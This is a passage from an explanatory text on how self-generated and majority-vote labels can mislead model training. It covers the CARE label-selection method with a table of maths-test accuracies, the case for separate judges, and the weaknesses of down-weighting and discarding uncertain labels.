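Suppose a model gives eight answers, of which six agree on a wrong result and two are right. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the majority answer is used as the label, each wrong answer gets 0.58 and each right one gets −1.73. With the true label, each wrong answer gets −0.58 and each right one gets 1.73, so the majority label exactly reverses the training signal. If none of the eight answers is right, the true label gives them all 0, so using it prevents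 the harm but teaches the model nothing new.

Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts how much each true label would change the training signal and requests those with the largest predicted effect. It keeps the majority labels it predicts are most reliable and drops the rest. It learns to make both predictions from the true labels it has already received. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests for three model sizes.

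| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true, chosen at random, and majority votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true, chosen by CARE, with some majority votes | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Adding true labels for randomly chosen problems made almost no difference, because the wrong majority votes on the other problems remained in the data. Training on those true labels alone worked better than including the majority votes. Choosing the problems on which the model was least certain helped little, because a model's confidence in a vote does not show whether the vote is right.

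In Dash and colleagues' experiments, separate, larger judges improved the score by 10.3 and 11.1 points after 500 steps. The best version of self-verification gained 3.1 points after 100 steps, and it needed examples with known labels and a penalty for approving failed answers. A separate labeller is therefore the stronger remedy when one is available, although the runs were not equally long. How much it helps depends on whether its mistakes differ from the learner's.

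The labeller also has to stay separate from the learner. Earlier work found that a single model trained on its own output becomes better aligned with its users as people select more of that output. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can fail when two models train on each other's output. Selecting more of one model's output changes the other model, which then changes the first through its own output. This indirect effect can outweigh the direct one and make the first model less aligned with the preferences of the people who did the selecting.

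**Down-weighting.** If a learner counts the same walk three times, giving each copy a weight of one third restores the correct probability of 0.731, but the learner must know which labels are copies. Lowering the weight of wrong labels mostly just delays their effect. In a loop with only self-made labels, it slows training without changing the result. When true labels are also present, the weight changes the balance between the two kinds. The exact balance hardly mattered in PerSPL, where raising the weight on real comparisons from 0.4 to 0.9 changed accuracy by at most 0.23 points. CARE multiplies the effect of each majority label by its estimated reliability. This estimate is a better basis for weighting than the learner's own confidence because it comes from true labels.

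**Discarding uncertain labels** removes the labels that the learner already doubts and leaves its confident mistakes. The robot that locked the gate would be 99.995% sure of its label after ten evenings, so any reasonable threshold would keep it. In PerSPL, keeping nearly all the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.19 points.

Discarding people whose preference is uncertain can also introduce an error. Suppose half of all walkers are careful, everyone has $\beta = 1$, and the learner sees five walks by each person. It labels a person only if one preference has a probability above 0.9, which requires at least four walks by the same route. The people it labels "careful" took L on 86.9% of their walks, although careful people in general do so 73.1% of the time. If the learner refits $\beta$ to the labelled people, it gets 1.89, nearly twice the true value. Relabelling everyone with the new $\beta$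 selects the same people again, so the estimate stays at 1.89.
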